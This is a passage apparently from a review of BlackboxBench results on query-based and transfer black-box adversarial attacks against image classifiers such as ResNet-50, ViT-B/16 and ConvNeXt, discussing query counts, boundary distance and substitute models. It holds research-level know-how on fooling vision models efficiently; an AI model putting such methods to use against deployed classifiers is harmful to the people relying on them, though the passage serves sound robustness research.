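### Why some images take so many queries

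Some images withstood every query-based attack, and others needed many queries with all of them. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to distance from the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. They mapped the predicted class on flat slices through the space of images and found that easy images lay close to several other classes, while hard ones lay well inside their own. This would explain the long right tail in most query counts, since the same few images need many queries under any attack.

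Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet photographs to between 32 and 400 pixels on each side and found that untargeted attacks under an ℓ∞ bound succeeded less often on the smaller images, even though the attacker had fewer values to search. One explanation is that each pixel value can change by up to ε, so a larger image allows a larger total change. The number of pixel values alone is therefore a poor guide to how many queries an attack will need.

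### Do the results carry over to newer networks?

BlackboxBench includes two designs newer than most of these attacks, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with design features adapted from transformers. The main text lists its Tiny version, but the supplement lists the larger Small version, with an accuracy of 83.62%. ViT-B/16 has an accuracy of 81.07%, compared with 76.13% for ResNet-50.

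Zheng and colleagues compare the networks by dividing the mean number of queries by the success rate, so a higher ratio means a harder target. ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 had higher ratios than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 under most attacks. Inception-v3 was about as hard to fool as the newer networks under some attacks, including Bandits and Parsimonious, and occasionally harder.

The ratio leaves out most of the queries made in failed attacks. Suppose one attack succeeds on half the images with a mean of 500 queries, and another succeeds on all of them with a mean of 1,000. Both have a ratio of 1,000. With a budget of 10,000 queries per image, however, the first attack makes 10,500 queries for every success, because each success comes with one failure that uses the full budget. Attacks on the newer networks tended to fail more often, so counting queries per success would probably widen their lead over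 ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the newer networks are harder to fool because their decision boundaries are smoother and less fragmented. Their evidence is a set of maps, each showing a two-dimensional slice of the input space through three photographs and only the ten most likely classes. Such a slice can miss most of the variation across the space's 150,528 dimensions. The networks were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show that architecture is the cause.

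ConvNeXt and transformers offered no more protection than ResNets when the attacker had full access to the network, but a black-box attacker needs more queries to find an adversarial example for these newer networks. Cheng and colleagues' Bayesian attacks also needed more queries on ViT-B/16 than on Inception-v3.

Attacks with substitute models also require the attacker to find a network that resembles the target. Zheng and colleagues tested transfer between twelve networks from two convolutional families, ResNet and ConvNeXt, and two transformer families, ViT and Swin. Adversarial examples transferred well within each family. They also transferred well between ConvNeXt and Swin, so the results didn't follow the division between convolutional networks and transformers. An attacker can't assume that any transformer will be a good substitute for ViT-B/16.

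Zheng and colleagues propose a measure of similarity that predicts transfer better. It compares which perturbations are likely to fool each network. Finding this out for the target, however, requires scores for many perturbations, and each score takes a query. The measure is therefore more useful to researchers studying transfer than to an attacker trying to save queries.

It is less clear whether the *attacks* keep their ranking on newer networks. In the 2026 results, RIBA did better relative to Square Attack on ViT-B/16 than on Inception-v3, and the label-only attacks DACES and CGBA swapped ranks between ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Square Attack's ranking is the one that most needs checking on transformers, because its design suits convolutional networks.
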